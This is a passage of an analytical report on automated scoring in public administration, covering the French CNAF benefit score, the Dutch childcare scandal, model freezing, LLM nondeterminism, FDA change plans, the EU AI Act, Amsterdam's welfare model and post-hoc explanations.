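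CNAF says it freezes the model for several years so that results from its own checks cannot feed back into the score and reinforce a bias. It also excluded sex, address and nationality, and kept other sensitive factors, such as the ages of children, only where the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. The frozen, readable score would satisfy three of the four versions of the requirement but not the fourth, which requires human-written rules, because its weights came from data.

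However, freezing the score left it out of date. CNAF built the previous version in 2018 from data that ended in March 2017 and used it until the end of 2025, so it took no account of a 2019 reform of the in-work benefit or a 2021 reform of housing benefit.

For most of that time, nobody outside CNAF could see the criteria in use. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, asked for the code in 2022. According to its *Application instituting proceedings*, CNAF refused, and an official commission on access to documents then advised that the old versions should be public. In March 2023 the association received the 2010 and 2014 versions, with some factors missing because they might still be in use. CNAF continued to withhold the 2018 version. A memo by the trade union CGT Finances quotes its explanation that fraudsters could build their files around the criteria.

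La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations nevertheless went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They used the old weights as evidence of how the current score probably worked, and argued that the fund must produce the current code to prove otherwise. Ten more organisations have since joined. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the French ombudsperson, the Defender of Rights, supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court. On 15 January 2026 the fund published the code of its new version, including the weights. That makes its earlier fear of fraudsters look exaggerated, though it may have judged the new factors harder to manipulate.

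The published weights have made the dispute much more specific. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the applicants argue that giving any protected characteristic an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination, because it makes a check more likely. They also cite CNAF's own study, which found some groups over-represented among the highest 5% of scores. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits, that its study is not reliable enough to prove discrimination, and that random checks would only shift the burden to other people. The applicants answer that a fact used to calculate a benefit is not necessarily a proper reason to investigate someone. A court can decide this kind of argument about grounds, which the parties could hardly have had about a model made of 400 decision trees.

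CNAF and the applicants also disagree about whether the score is a "decision" under the GDPR. CNAF says it is not, partly because inspectors do not see the scores. The applicants rely on the *SCHUFA* judgment and point out that inspectors receive their lists sorted by score. According to minutes of the fund's ethics committee quoted by La Quadrature du Net, inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%.

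The Conseil d'État had not ruled when the applicants filed these observations in February 2026, and they expected a hearing that spring. No court has established how many people the score has harmed, if any. The score covers more than 13 million households a month and led to 166,000 checks in 2024, according to CNAF. These were under 1% of all its checks but almost half of its home visits and other on-site inspections.

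### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for review, who was not told why the score was high. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

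This case is the strongest evidence here for the readable-criteria rule. Parents could not see the nationality indicator, and the reviewing official had no explanation to check. Freezing the model would not have helped, because it would have kept using nationality.

But the model only selected people for scrutiny, and it was not the only source of suspicion. Officials also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The repayment demands that followed ruined many families. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority demanded the entire year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and was €200 short in its own payments could owe the full €10,000. The tax authority read the statute as requiring this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed for years, until it reversed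 its position in October 2019.

This all-or-nothing rule was fixed, simple and written by people, and parents with a lawyer could have foreseen its effect. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents were eventually entitled to compensation.

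### Publication, lawfulness and appeals

People who expect fixed criteria to protect them are usually also relying on three other conditions: the authority publishes the criteria, the criteria are legally correct, and an appeal both corrects the person's own result and leads the authority to repair a faulty rule. The table gives a judgment on whether each condition would have prevented the harm.

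| System | Publication | Correctness in law | Working appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, the method was public by 2017 | Yes | Yes, if the first rulings had changed the formula |
| MiDAS | Partly, people could have disputed the averaging | Yes | Yes, if the accusations had reached people |
| Idaho budgets | Largely, experts found the flaws once they saw the formula | Yes, if the state had tested it | Only with access to the formula |
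| Houston ratings | Yes, if teachers could also rerun the calculation | Unclear | Only with access to the calculation |
| French score | It would have allowed an earlier challenge | Undecided in February 2026 | Doubtful, if the score is not a "decision" |
| Dutch benefits | Yes for nationality, no for the repayment rule | Yes | Yes, if judges had weighed the hardship |

Lawful criteria would have prevented the most harm, and whether criteria are lawful has little to do with whether they change. Someone has to compare the formula with the statute before it is used. This is easier for a short written rule than for a model with 400 decision trees, which counts in favour of readable criteria. But in Australia, the government's own lawyers made the comparison and the scheme went ahead anyway.

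Publishing the criteria matters most when an appeal depends on them. An Idaho resident who did not know how much any answer counted toward the budget could argue only that the budget was too small. But publication is little use to people who don't know that a program was involved, and a family whose benefits are under investigation is unlikely to look up odds ratios. The Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) reports few complaints about algorithms in France, and explains that people complain about the outcome because they cannot see the process behind it.

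Fixing the criteria does make the other protections more useful. In Idaho, experts could examine the formula that had cut their clients' budgets because it was still available. If it had kept adjusting itself, they would have had to obtain and examine every old version.

### Striking down a rule for everyone

Defenders of fixed criteria can accept all these failures and still argue that a fixed rule's mistakes are easier to find and correct. A wrong rule produces the same mistake in every case, so one test case can expose it and a court can strike it down for everyone at once. When officials misjudge people individually, finding the mistakes requires reopening each file.

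Robodebt partly supports this. Six months after the *Amato* ruling, the government announced that it would refund hundreds of thousands of debts, which it could identify because they all rested on averaging. By contrast, the Dutch authorities have spent years assessing families one at a time, though this is partly because they also compensate people for losses such as homes and jobs. The Houston judge made the related point about secrecy that a court does not have to force a company to reveal its formula, because it can forbid the public body to use a formula that nobody can check.

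The same uniformity multiplies the harm while the rule is in force, so the reply depends on how quickly a court acts.

| System | First use | End of the practice, or first major ruling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Agency stops automatic fraud findings, 2015 | About 2 years |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Federal Court, November 2019 | Over 4 years |
| Idaho budgets | 2011 | District court, March 2016 | Nearly 5 years |
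| Houston ratings | 2011–12 school year | District court, May 2017 | Over 5 years |
| French score, 2018 version | Late 2019 | Replaced in January 2026 without a ruling | About 6 years |
| Dutch risk model | 2013 | Data protection authority, July 2020 | About 7 years |

The learning model lasted longest, but six cases are too few to attribute this to learning. All six are known because something went badly wrong or somebody sued, so they don't include wrong rules that an agency quietly corrected after a month. The fixed rules still lasted between two and six years, which is a long time for people to live with a false debt or a reduced care budget. Courts can sometimes act sooner. In Idaho, a judge protected the first plaintiffs' budgets in 2012 while the case continued, and later extended the protection to others.

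An authority can also prevent a test case from deciding anything. Before *Amato*, another Australian, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court, and the government recalculated it to zero before a judge could rule on averaging. Similarly, a frozen model gives critics a fixed version to challenge only until the authority replaces it. In France, the applicants challenged the 2018 version of the score, but CNAF replaced it before the hearing, so they have asked the court, as a fallback, to judge the new version. French procedure allows this when a later change has made a regulation unlawful. In January 2026, they were still asking for the old version's weights.

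In Australia, most of the delay came between the first finding and its application to other cases. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that income averaging could not prove a debt, but the department kept using it for another 32 months. The royal commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance benefit decisions with wider legal significance, and that the department set up a system to bring them to its senior lawyers.

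## Would freezing the model satisfy the requirement?

Freezing a model would satisfy the parts of the requirement that forbid unsupervised change. It would do much less to satisfy the duty to give reasons, because freezing an opaque model doesn't make it easier to understand. Authorities may well offer to freeze their models anyway, since this costs little at first and lets them keep using opaque ones.

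### How to freeze a model and rerun a decision

Suppose the border authority finishes training its 400 trees in January. It saves the trees, the cut-off and the code that turns a booking into the model's inputs in one file with a version number. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and deposits the hash with the supervisory authority. Changing a single number in the file would produce a different hash, so anyone can later check whether a file is the original.

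While the model is in use, the system logs each booking exactly as the model received it, together with the version number, the total and the officer's decision. The log must include inputs that the system calculated at the time. For example, if one input is how often the traveller has flown the route, that number may well have changed in the database by the summer.

A man searched by officers in March might sue in September. His expert would load the January version of the model, check its hash and enter the logged booking. If the model returns the logged total, the court has good evidence that this version produced the flag. If the total is different, either the log is wrong or the authority was running something else. The Chaos Computer Club wanted the Hesse police to keep version records for checks of this kind.

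Logging partly conflicts with data protection. A complete log would contain every passenger's booking, and the Court of Justice held in the PNR case that authorities may not keep everyone's data longer than six months. To rerun the model on bookings it flagged before then, an authority would need a legal basis for keeping those bookings until the passengers' time to sue has run out.

With these records, the authority can show that nobody has changed the criteria without approval, and the judge can examine the exact model that flagged the man. The man still doesn't learn why it flagged him, because the rerun confirms only that his total was, say, 61 and the cut-off was 50.

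### The PNR judgment and the French test

Freezing the model would satisfy paragraph 194 of the PNR judgment if the paragraph bans only systems that change their own criteria in use, but not if it bans all machine learning. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) argues that authorities would struggle to find a learning system that escapes the ban. One of its two reasons is that a system for detecting unknown patterns continuously receives new data and so keeps updating its rules. But an authority can choose to stop the updates.

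The other reason is harder to answer. Even if people choose the features before training, the model learns how to combine them during training, so the finished system's rules are not pre-determined. Freezing the model afterward does not change this. A frozen model meets the requirement if "pre-determined" means only that the rules existed before the passenger booked, but not if people must also have determined them.

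Freezing the model does little to address the objection in paragraph 195, which concerns opacity and the right to a remedy. Using pre-determined criteria does not remove the duty to explain either. Kuşkonmaz notes that when the Court set conditions for systems that use such criteria, it relied on an earlier case about visa refusals. This suggests that the authority must explain how the system reached its decision about the particular person, as well as how it works in general. Rerunning a frozen model reproduces the decision without explaining it. Freezing does give experts a stable model to test, which any method of explaining the model would also need.

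Freezing the model would satisfy only part of the French rule, too. A frozen model cannot revise its own rules, so the ban on unvalidated self-revision does not apply, but the office using it must still explain each decision in detail. The Conseil constitutionnel also requires the office to control the model, and an office that rents its model from a company might not control it.

### Why a frozen language model can change its answer

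An authority might use a large language model to read case files and judge whether they meet a condition. Even if its parameters are frozen, the model can give different answers to the same question. One reason is that it writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, and the software is usually designed to pick each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the software always pick the most likely token, but the answers can still differ.

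The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because each 1,004 rounds to 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

A system with a cut-off of 1,005 would let a passenger through using the first order and flag him using the second. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and it may split up the additions differently for different batch sizes. A person's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

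The company asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. When the company made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

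The variation affects verdicts as well as harmless details, such as whether an answer says Queens or New York City. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments: seven models, each available to customers by two routes. Each deployment had to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a regulatory condition. Suzuki sent 70 requests to each deployment, five times on each of two days. Twelve of the fourteen changed at least one verdict. In one case, the same model answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

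Much of this variation may have come from random sampling, because twelve of the deployments rejected or ignored the temperature setting. But one of the two that ran at temperature 0 also changed its verdict on four of the 70 requests. The passages that the models quoted as evidence changed more often than the verdicts, which matters because officials rely on those passages to check the answer.

Suzuki then ran an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a single machine. When Suzuki fixed the order in which the machine added numbers, each request got the same answer every time, even when eight senders used the machine at once. Without a fixed order, the wording varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict on five. Fixing the order made the run take 18% longer.

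Other measurements of the cost are higher:

| Source | Measured cost of fixing the order of addition |
|---|---|
| Suzuki | 18% more time |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 texts |
| *LLM-42* | 56% less output when one request in a batch needs it |
| *CoRun* | Up to 74% less output |

*LLM-42* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) propose methods with less overhead. *LLM-42* lets the server work at full speed, then checks the result and redoes it if necessary. *CoRun* pads the batches to keep their shape constant. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the calculation, which lets the server keep its standard software. A border authority that screens a few thousand difficult files a day could probably accept the overhead of any of these methods, but a company serving millions of customers has less reason to do so.

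Changing the hardware can also change the verdicts. When Suzuki moved the system to a different kind of graphics processor, 30 of 650 verdicts changed although the requests were identical. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results on three generations of processor, but demonstrates it only for one type of calculation inside the model. An authority that expects lawsuits years later should therefore keep the old machine or accept that some reruns will not match the original verdicts.

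If an exact rerun is impossible, the authority can still store every answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for hosted models, and notes that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. A stored answer proves what the model wrote but, as Suzuki points out, it cannot show that the approved system still produces that answer.

The 400 trees avoid almost all of this variation because a program can easily add 400 numbers in the same order every time. For language models, a law that only forbids changes to the parameters would allow two people with identical files to receive different decisions. To prevent this, the law would also have to require identical outputs for identical inputs.

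### What else has to be frozen

A language model's answer depends on more than its parameters. Suppose the border authority gives a frozen model written instructions that list cash payment as a warning sign, and a supervisor later deletes that line. The criteria have changed even though the hash of the parameters is the same. They can also change without anyone editing the instructions. If the model looks up police bulletins before it answers, a new bulletin about a smuggling route may make it start flagging that route.

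Some systems also write notes about past cases and read them later. For example, a model might record on Monday that three searches of people who paid cash found nothing, then treat cash payment as less suspicious on Tuesday. It would have learned while in use, even though its parameters are frozen. It would also have done what paragraph 194 forbids, because it changed the weight of a criterion without human intervention. Courts that equate self-learning with retraining could easily miss this.

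A useful freeze therefore has to cover everything except the case. Suzuki's record of the configuration includes the instructions, the possible verdicts, the search settings, the parameters, the server software and the type of processor. Documents are harder to freeze because an authority wants its bulletins to be current. It could keep dated copies and require an official to approve each bulletin before the model may read it, which is the supervised-change rule applied to documents. The authority could require the same approval for stored notes, or switch the memory off.

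An authority that uses a hosted model may be unable to freeze it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may silently replace a model with a new version under the same name. In Suzuki's test, one model gave the same verdicts all day, but a few had changed by the next day under the same model name. Suzuki could not tell why. An authority in that position would struggle to show that it controls changes to the algorithm, as the French rule requires.

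### Drift

Drift is the loss of accuracy as the world becomes less like a model's training data. The mix of cases may change, for example when a new airline brings in many travellers who book late. A factor may also stop predicting smuggling. If smugglers learn that cash attracts attention and switch to cards, the passenger score will still give 3 points to people who merely like cash.

Heart surgery provides a well-documented example. European surgeons used 1995 data to build EuroSCORE, a points table that predicts a patient's risk of dying. In *EuroSCORE II* (2012), Nashef and colleagues applied the unchanged table to more than 22,000 patients who had operations in 2010. It predicted that 5.8% would die, but only 3.9% did, because surgery had improved.

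In a 2017 study of acute kidney injury, Davis and colleagues trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven remained good at ranking patients by risk but increasingly overstated that risk. A system with a fixed cut-off would therefore flag more and more people whose real risk hadn't risen. The simpler regression models drifted further than the more complex random forest and neural network, so readable criteria do not necessarily stay accurate longer than opaque ones.

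*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found that quality declined over time in 91% of cases. These results don't show how fast a border score's quality would decline. It might decline faster than a hospital model's, because smugglers, unlike patients, try to mislead the model by looking like ordinary travellers.

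Written rules go out of date too. In the early 1970s, US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The threshold was still $10,000 in 2024, although prices had risen more than sevenfold, so the rule covered far smaller sums in real terms than it originally had. Every fixed criterion is therefore prone to drift, whoever wrote it. People often find drift easier to notice in a written rule, because anyone can see that $10,000 is no longer a remarkable sum. To detect it in a model of 400 decision trees, somebody has to keep measuring the results.

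The obvious remedy is to retrain the model and freeze the new version, but under the frozen-model rule each version needs a new authorisation, which can take months. In the second quarter of 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 170.5 days to decide on AI devices that used its ordinary route, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. During that time, the manufacturer can sell only the old version, even if the new one is better.

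### The FDA's change plans

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described most of the machine-learning software it had authorised as "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. A language model that gives different verdicts on the same input is not locked under that definition, even if its parameters have not changed. The FDA also proposed there a way to authorise planned changes together with the device, and Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The FDA now calls the document describing those changes a predetermined change control plan.

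The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) describes a plan with three parts. First, the manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, such as retraining on data from new patients or accepting images from another brand of scanner. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

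Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without asking again. The agency recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, as will most changes to the plan itself. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally considered adulterated and misbranded by law, and the FDA may seize it or go to court. The agency also recommends telling users what has changed and how well the new version performs.

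A plan can even cover continuous learning, in which software installs updates automatically. The FDA says it will consider such plans and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, made under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same preset targets as the old one for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. The plan did not require anyone to state which features of a patient's data the new version relies on.

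Few devices have such plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents gave the planned changes for 90% of the plans and the method for making those changes for 83%.

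*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, at 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). The two studies used different samples, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Innolitics found that twelve authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 mentioned a plan, which suggests that use is growing from a low level. Dabek and colleagues see the low numbers as a missed opportunity and think manufacturers face barriers that are still unidentified.

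### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in policing, border control and welfare. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning while in use, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

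The Act therefore allows self-learning systems under certain conditions. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later learning. Without such precautions, a border system might search more people on one route, find more drugs there simply because it searched more, and raise the route's points again. High-risk systems must also log events automatically. Suzuki notes that the high-risk duties apply only from 2028 for medical devices that need an outside assessment.

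The authority would have to satisfy both the Act and the PNR Directive, because a self-adjusting passenger score could comply with Article 43 and still be unlawful under paragraph 194.

The main difference from the American system is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of most systems for policing, borders and welfare carry out the conformity assessment themselves. So a company could write a plan that allows broad future changes to its system and then approve that plan itself. National authorities can investigate later, but by then the system may have been in use for years.

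### Are planned changes a fair substitute for fixed criteria?

Planned changes can be a fair substitute when the affected person mainly wants an accurate result. A patient with a lung disease wants the right diagnosis and has little reason to plan around the device's criteria. Doctors can often check later whether a diagnosis was correct, so the manufacturer can test each new version against reliable results. If the manufacturer promises that the next version will perform at least as well, the patient gets most of what matters to them.

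A traveller or a benefit claimant needs more than that. Suppose the border authority gets approval to refit the passenger score every three months. The authority may not add factors or change the threshold of 5, and no factor may move more than 1 point from its original value.

| Traveller | Original score | Lowest under the plan | Highest under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 3, passes | 2, passes | 4, passes |
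| Late booking, cash | 5, flagged | 3, passes | 7, flagged |
| Late booking, suspect route | 4, passes | 2, passes | 6, flagged |
| All three | 7, flagged | 4, passes | 10, flagged |

Under these limits, the plan guarantees only that nobody will be flagged for a single factor. Any combination of two or more factors might or might not lead to a flag. The authority could make its decisions foreseeable again by publishing each new table before it takes effect, as a parliament does with tax rates, although it might refuse to do this for a secret screening system.

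The plan works even less well for the 400 trees, because they have no readable weights to limit. The authority could only set targets for results, such as finding as many smugglers as before with no more searches. Reliable testing would also be difficult, because officers only learn whether someone carried drugs by searching them. The authority would have to search some travellers at random to learn about the smugglers the model missed, since records of flagged passengers contain little information about them.

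Whether a plan satisfies the courts depends on who approves each update. If an official checks the new version before release, the plan meets the supervised-change rule and adds an outside review that the rule doesn't require. The plan still fails a strict reading of the frozen-model rule, because the new version has no authorisation of its own. If the software installs its own updates within preset limits, a person has approved the limits but not the change, which probably satisfies neither the French rule nor paragraph 194.

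## Would interpretability satisfy the requirement?

Interpretability would satisfy most of the requirement if it means using a model that people can read, because officials can adopt the model's criteria before applying them to anyone. Explanations produced after an opaque model has made a decision are much less reliable, and they come too late for anyone who needed to plan around the rule. EU law still accepts such explanations for many decisions, and in 2025 the CJEU set out what they must contain.

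### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she could not afford it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency had told her little beyond her score and that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

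The agency lost in October 2019, but it sent CK nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then took the city to court, where an expert set out what the agency should disclose: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data count as the same. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation. The Vienna court had reason to think she needed to check it, because the agency's account made her look like a very good customer, yet she had been refused a €10 contract because of the real assessment.

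The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. She needs the explanation because the GDPR also lets her contest the decision and give her point of view, and she can hardly do either without knowing the grounds. If the agency's account differed from the real assessment, the agency has to explain the difference.

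The CJEU said that a company does not meet this duty by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also said that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. By that standard, a company that used the passenger score could probably explain it in two sentences, but a printout of the 400 trees would not be an adequate explanation.

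A company can no longer refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. If it wants to withhold information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance.

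The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which since *SCHUFA* can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. It does not directly bind police who screen passengers for crime, because the GDPR leaves police work to a separate directive. But any court would want to know what was "actually applied". A judge reviewing a flag needs its true grounds, a ground that the passenger can dispute, and a way to find out whether the system treats other people the same way.

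### Learning a table that people can adopt

The simplest way to give true grounds is to use a model whose calculation people can follow. Suppose the border authority has records of 1,000 passengers whom officers searched, with these invented results:

| Facts in the booking | Searched | Carrying drugs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 400 | 4 |
| Late booking only | 200 | 4 |
| Suspect route only | 150 | 3 |
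| Cash only | 100 | 4 |
| Late booking, suspect route | 60 | 2 |
| Late booking, cash | 40 | 10 |
| Cash, suspect route | 30 | 9 |
| All three | 20 | 12 |

The authority also has to tell the program what counts as a good table. It can reuse the formula under which a missed smuggler costs 20 and a needless search costs 1. The program then tries out points and thresholds and calculates the cost of each combination. With 2 points for a late booking, 3 for cash, 2 for the route and a threshold of 5, the table flags the last three rows. It misses 17 smugglers and flags 59 innocent people:

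cost = 20 × 17 + 59 = 399

Lowering the threshold to 4 would also flag late bookings on the suspect route. That would catch two more smugglers but add 58 needless searches, raising the cost to 417. No other table has a cost below 399.

If each of three factors can receive 0 to 5 points and the threshold can be anything from 1 to 15, there are 3,240 candidates, and a computer can try them all in an instant. With 20 factors and points from −5 to 5, there are more than 600 billion billion ways to assign the points alone. Programs for larger problems therefore use mathematical shortcuts to rule out many candidates at once.

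The same records could also produce a rule list, which is a series of if-then statements read from the top:

- If the passenger paid cash and booked late, flag.
- Otherwise, if the passenger paid cash and is on the suspect route, flag.
- Otherwise, pass.

A program learns such a list by trying different conditions in different orders, usually with a small penalty for each extra rule to keep the list short. This list flags exactly the same people as the points table, and so does a table with 1, 2 and 1 points and a threshold of 3. Because all three fit the data equally well, the authority can pick whichever its officers and the courts will find easiest to use.

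Officials can also edit what the program produces. If a lawyer warns that the suspect route is a proxy for ethnic origin, the authority can remove it and run the search again. The best remaining table flags everyone who paid in cash, at a cost of 415. It catches four more smugglers than before but flags 155 innocent people instead of 59. A minister can use those figures to decide whether removing the route is worth it, which nobody could do by reading the 400 trees.

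Once the minister signs the table, the authority could delete the program that found it, and officers would apply the table like any other fixed criteria. Only the rule that humans must write the criteria would forbid this.

Tables this short work only with facts that somebody can name and record, so they are little use for recognising an abandoned bag on video. When a short table is too crude, an authority can use an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results. Income, for example, might raise the score steeply at first and then hardly at all. A person can still see what each factor contributed, but has to read a set of graphs instead of three numbers. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, found that such models predicted long-term unemployment in Switzerland nearly as well as the best opaque ones.

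### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tested an explainable boosting machine on real welfare applicants. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019 to select applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

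Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. When journalists asked for the documents, the city quickly released them, along with several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts this with the outlet's other investigations, in which reporters fought for more than a year to get similar material.

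Before the pilot, the city ran the model on earlier applications, and its staff reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was biased even though nationality was not one of its inputs. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, had tended to wrongly flag Dutch nationals more often.

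To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data so that the past errors of people with non-Western nationalities counted for less. The new version looked fair on the old applications. But when the city used it on all incoming applications in mid-2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that were justified barely rose. The city shelved the project that November.

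Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the decline. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, while caseworkers picked out only about 7% of recipients. The city also admitted that deciding which cases were worth investigating had been partly subjective. Every factor in the model may have been readable, but the model was trained to reproduce a judgment that the city had never clearly defined.

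The pilot is therefore weaker evidence for readable criteria than one might expect. People could see the model's real grounds, and outsiders could enter an imaginary applicant and see how the score changed. But nobody could have predicted from the model's 15 curves that it would wrongly flag women more often. The city discovered this only by checking the results for each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model.

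Even then, the results depended on what the city chose to measure. For the original model, the figures were:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants in the second row and to Dutch applicants in the third. When the true rates differ between groups, improving one measure will usually worsen another. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A court could review that policy decision, but an explanation of an individual score would not reveal it.

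In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop. It argued that, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, screening everyone was disproportionate and affected fundamental rights. It did not complain that the model was hard to understand.

The model was also only one part of the process. Under the procedure in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third decided. An applicant who lost her benefit would need to know their reasons as well as why the model flagged her. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of an opaque fraud model in a major Dutch city, notes more generally that researchers who study explanation rarely consider the institutions in which models operate.

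### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

An authority that wants to keep its 400 trees can use a second program to explain each flag. Most such programs use feature attribution, which scores each fact in the booking by how much it contributed to the flag. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the passenger's booking and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies most like the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. SHAP starts from a comparison traveller, or a group of them, and switches that traveller's facts to the passenger's one at a time. It averages how much each fact changes the output across every possible order of switching, or estimates that average.

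The passenger score shows why the answer can vary. Take the man who booked late and paid in cash but is not on the suspect route. He has 5 points, so the system flags him. SHAP's explanation of the flag depends on the traveller with whom it compares him:

| Comparison traveller, not on the suspect route | Share due to late booking | Share due to cash |
|---|---|---|
| Booked early, paid by card | 1/2 | 1/2 |
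| Booked early, paid cash | 1 | 0 |
| Booked late, paid by card | 0 | 1 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same man and the same score. An authority that did not want to discuss cash could compare him with other cash payers and report that his late booking was entirely responsible for his score. If he had the points table, he could object that this left out his 3 points for cash, but with the trees he would have only the authority's explanation.

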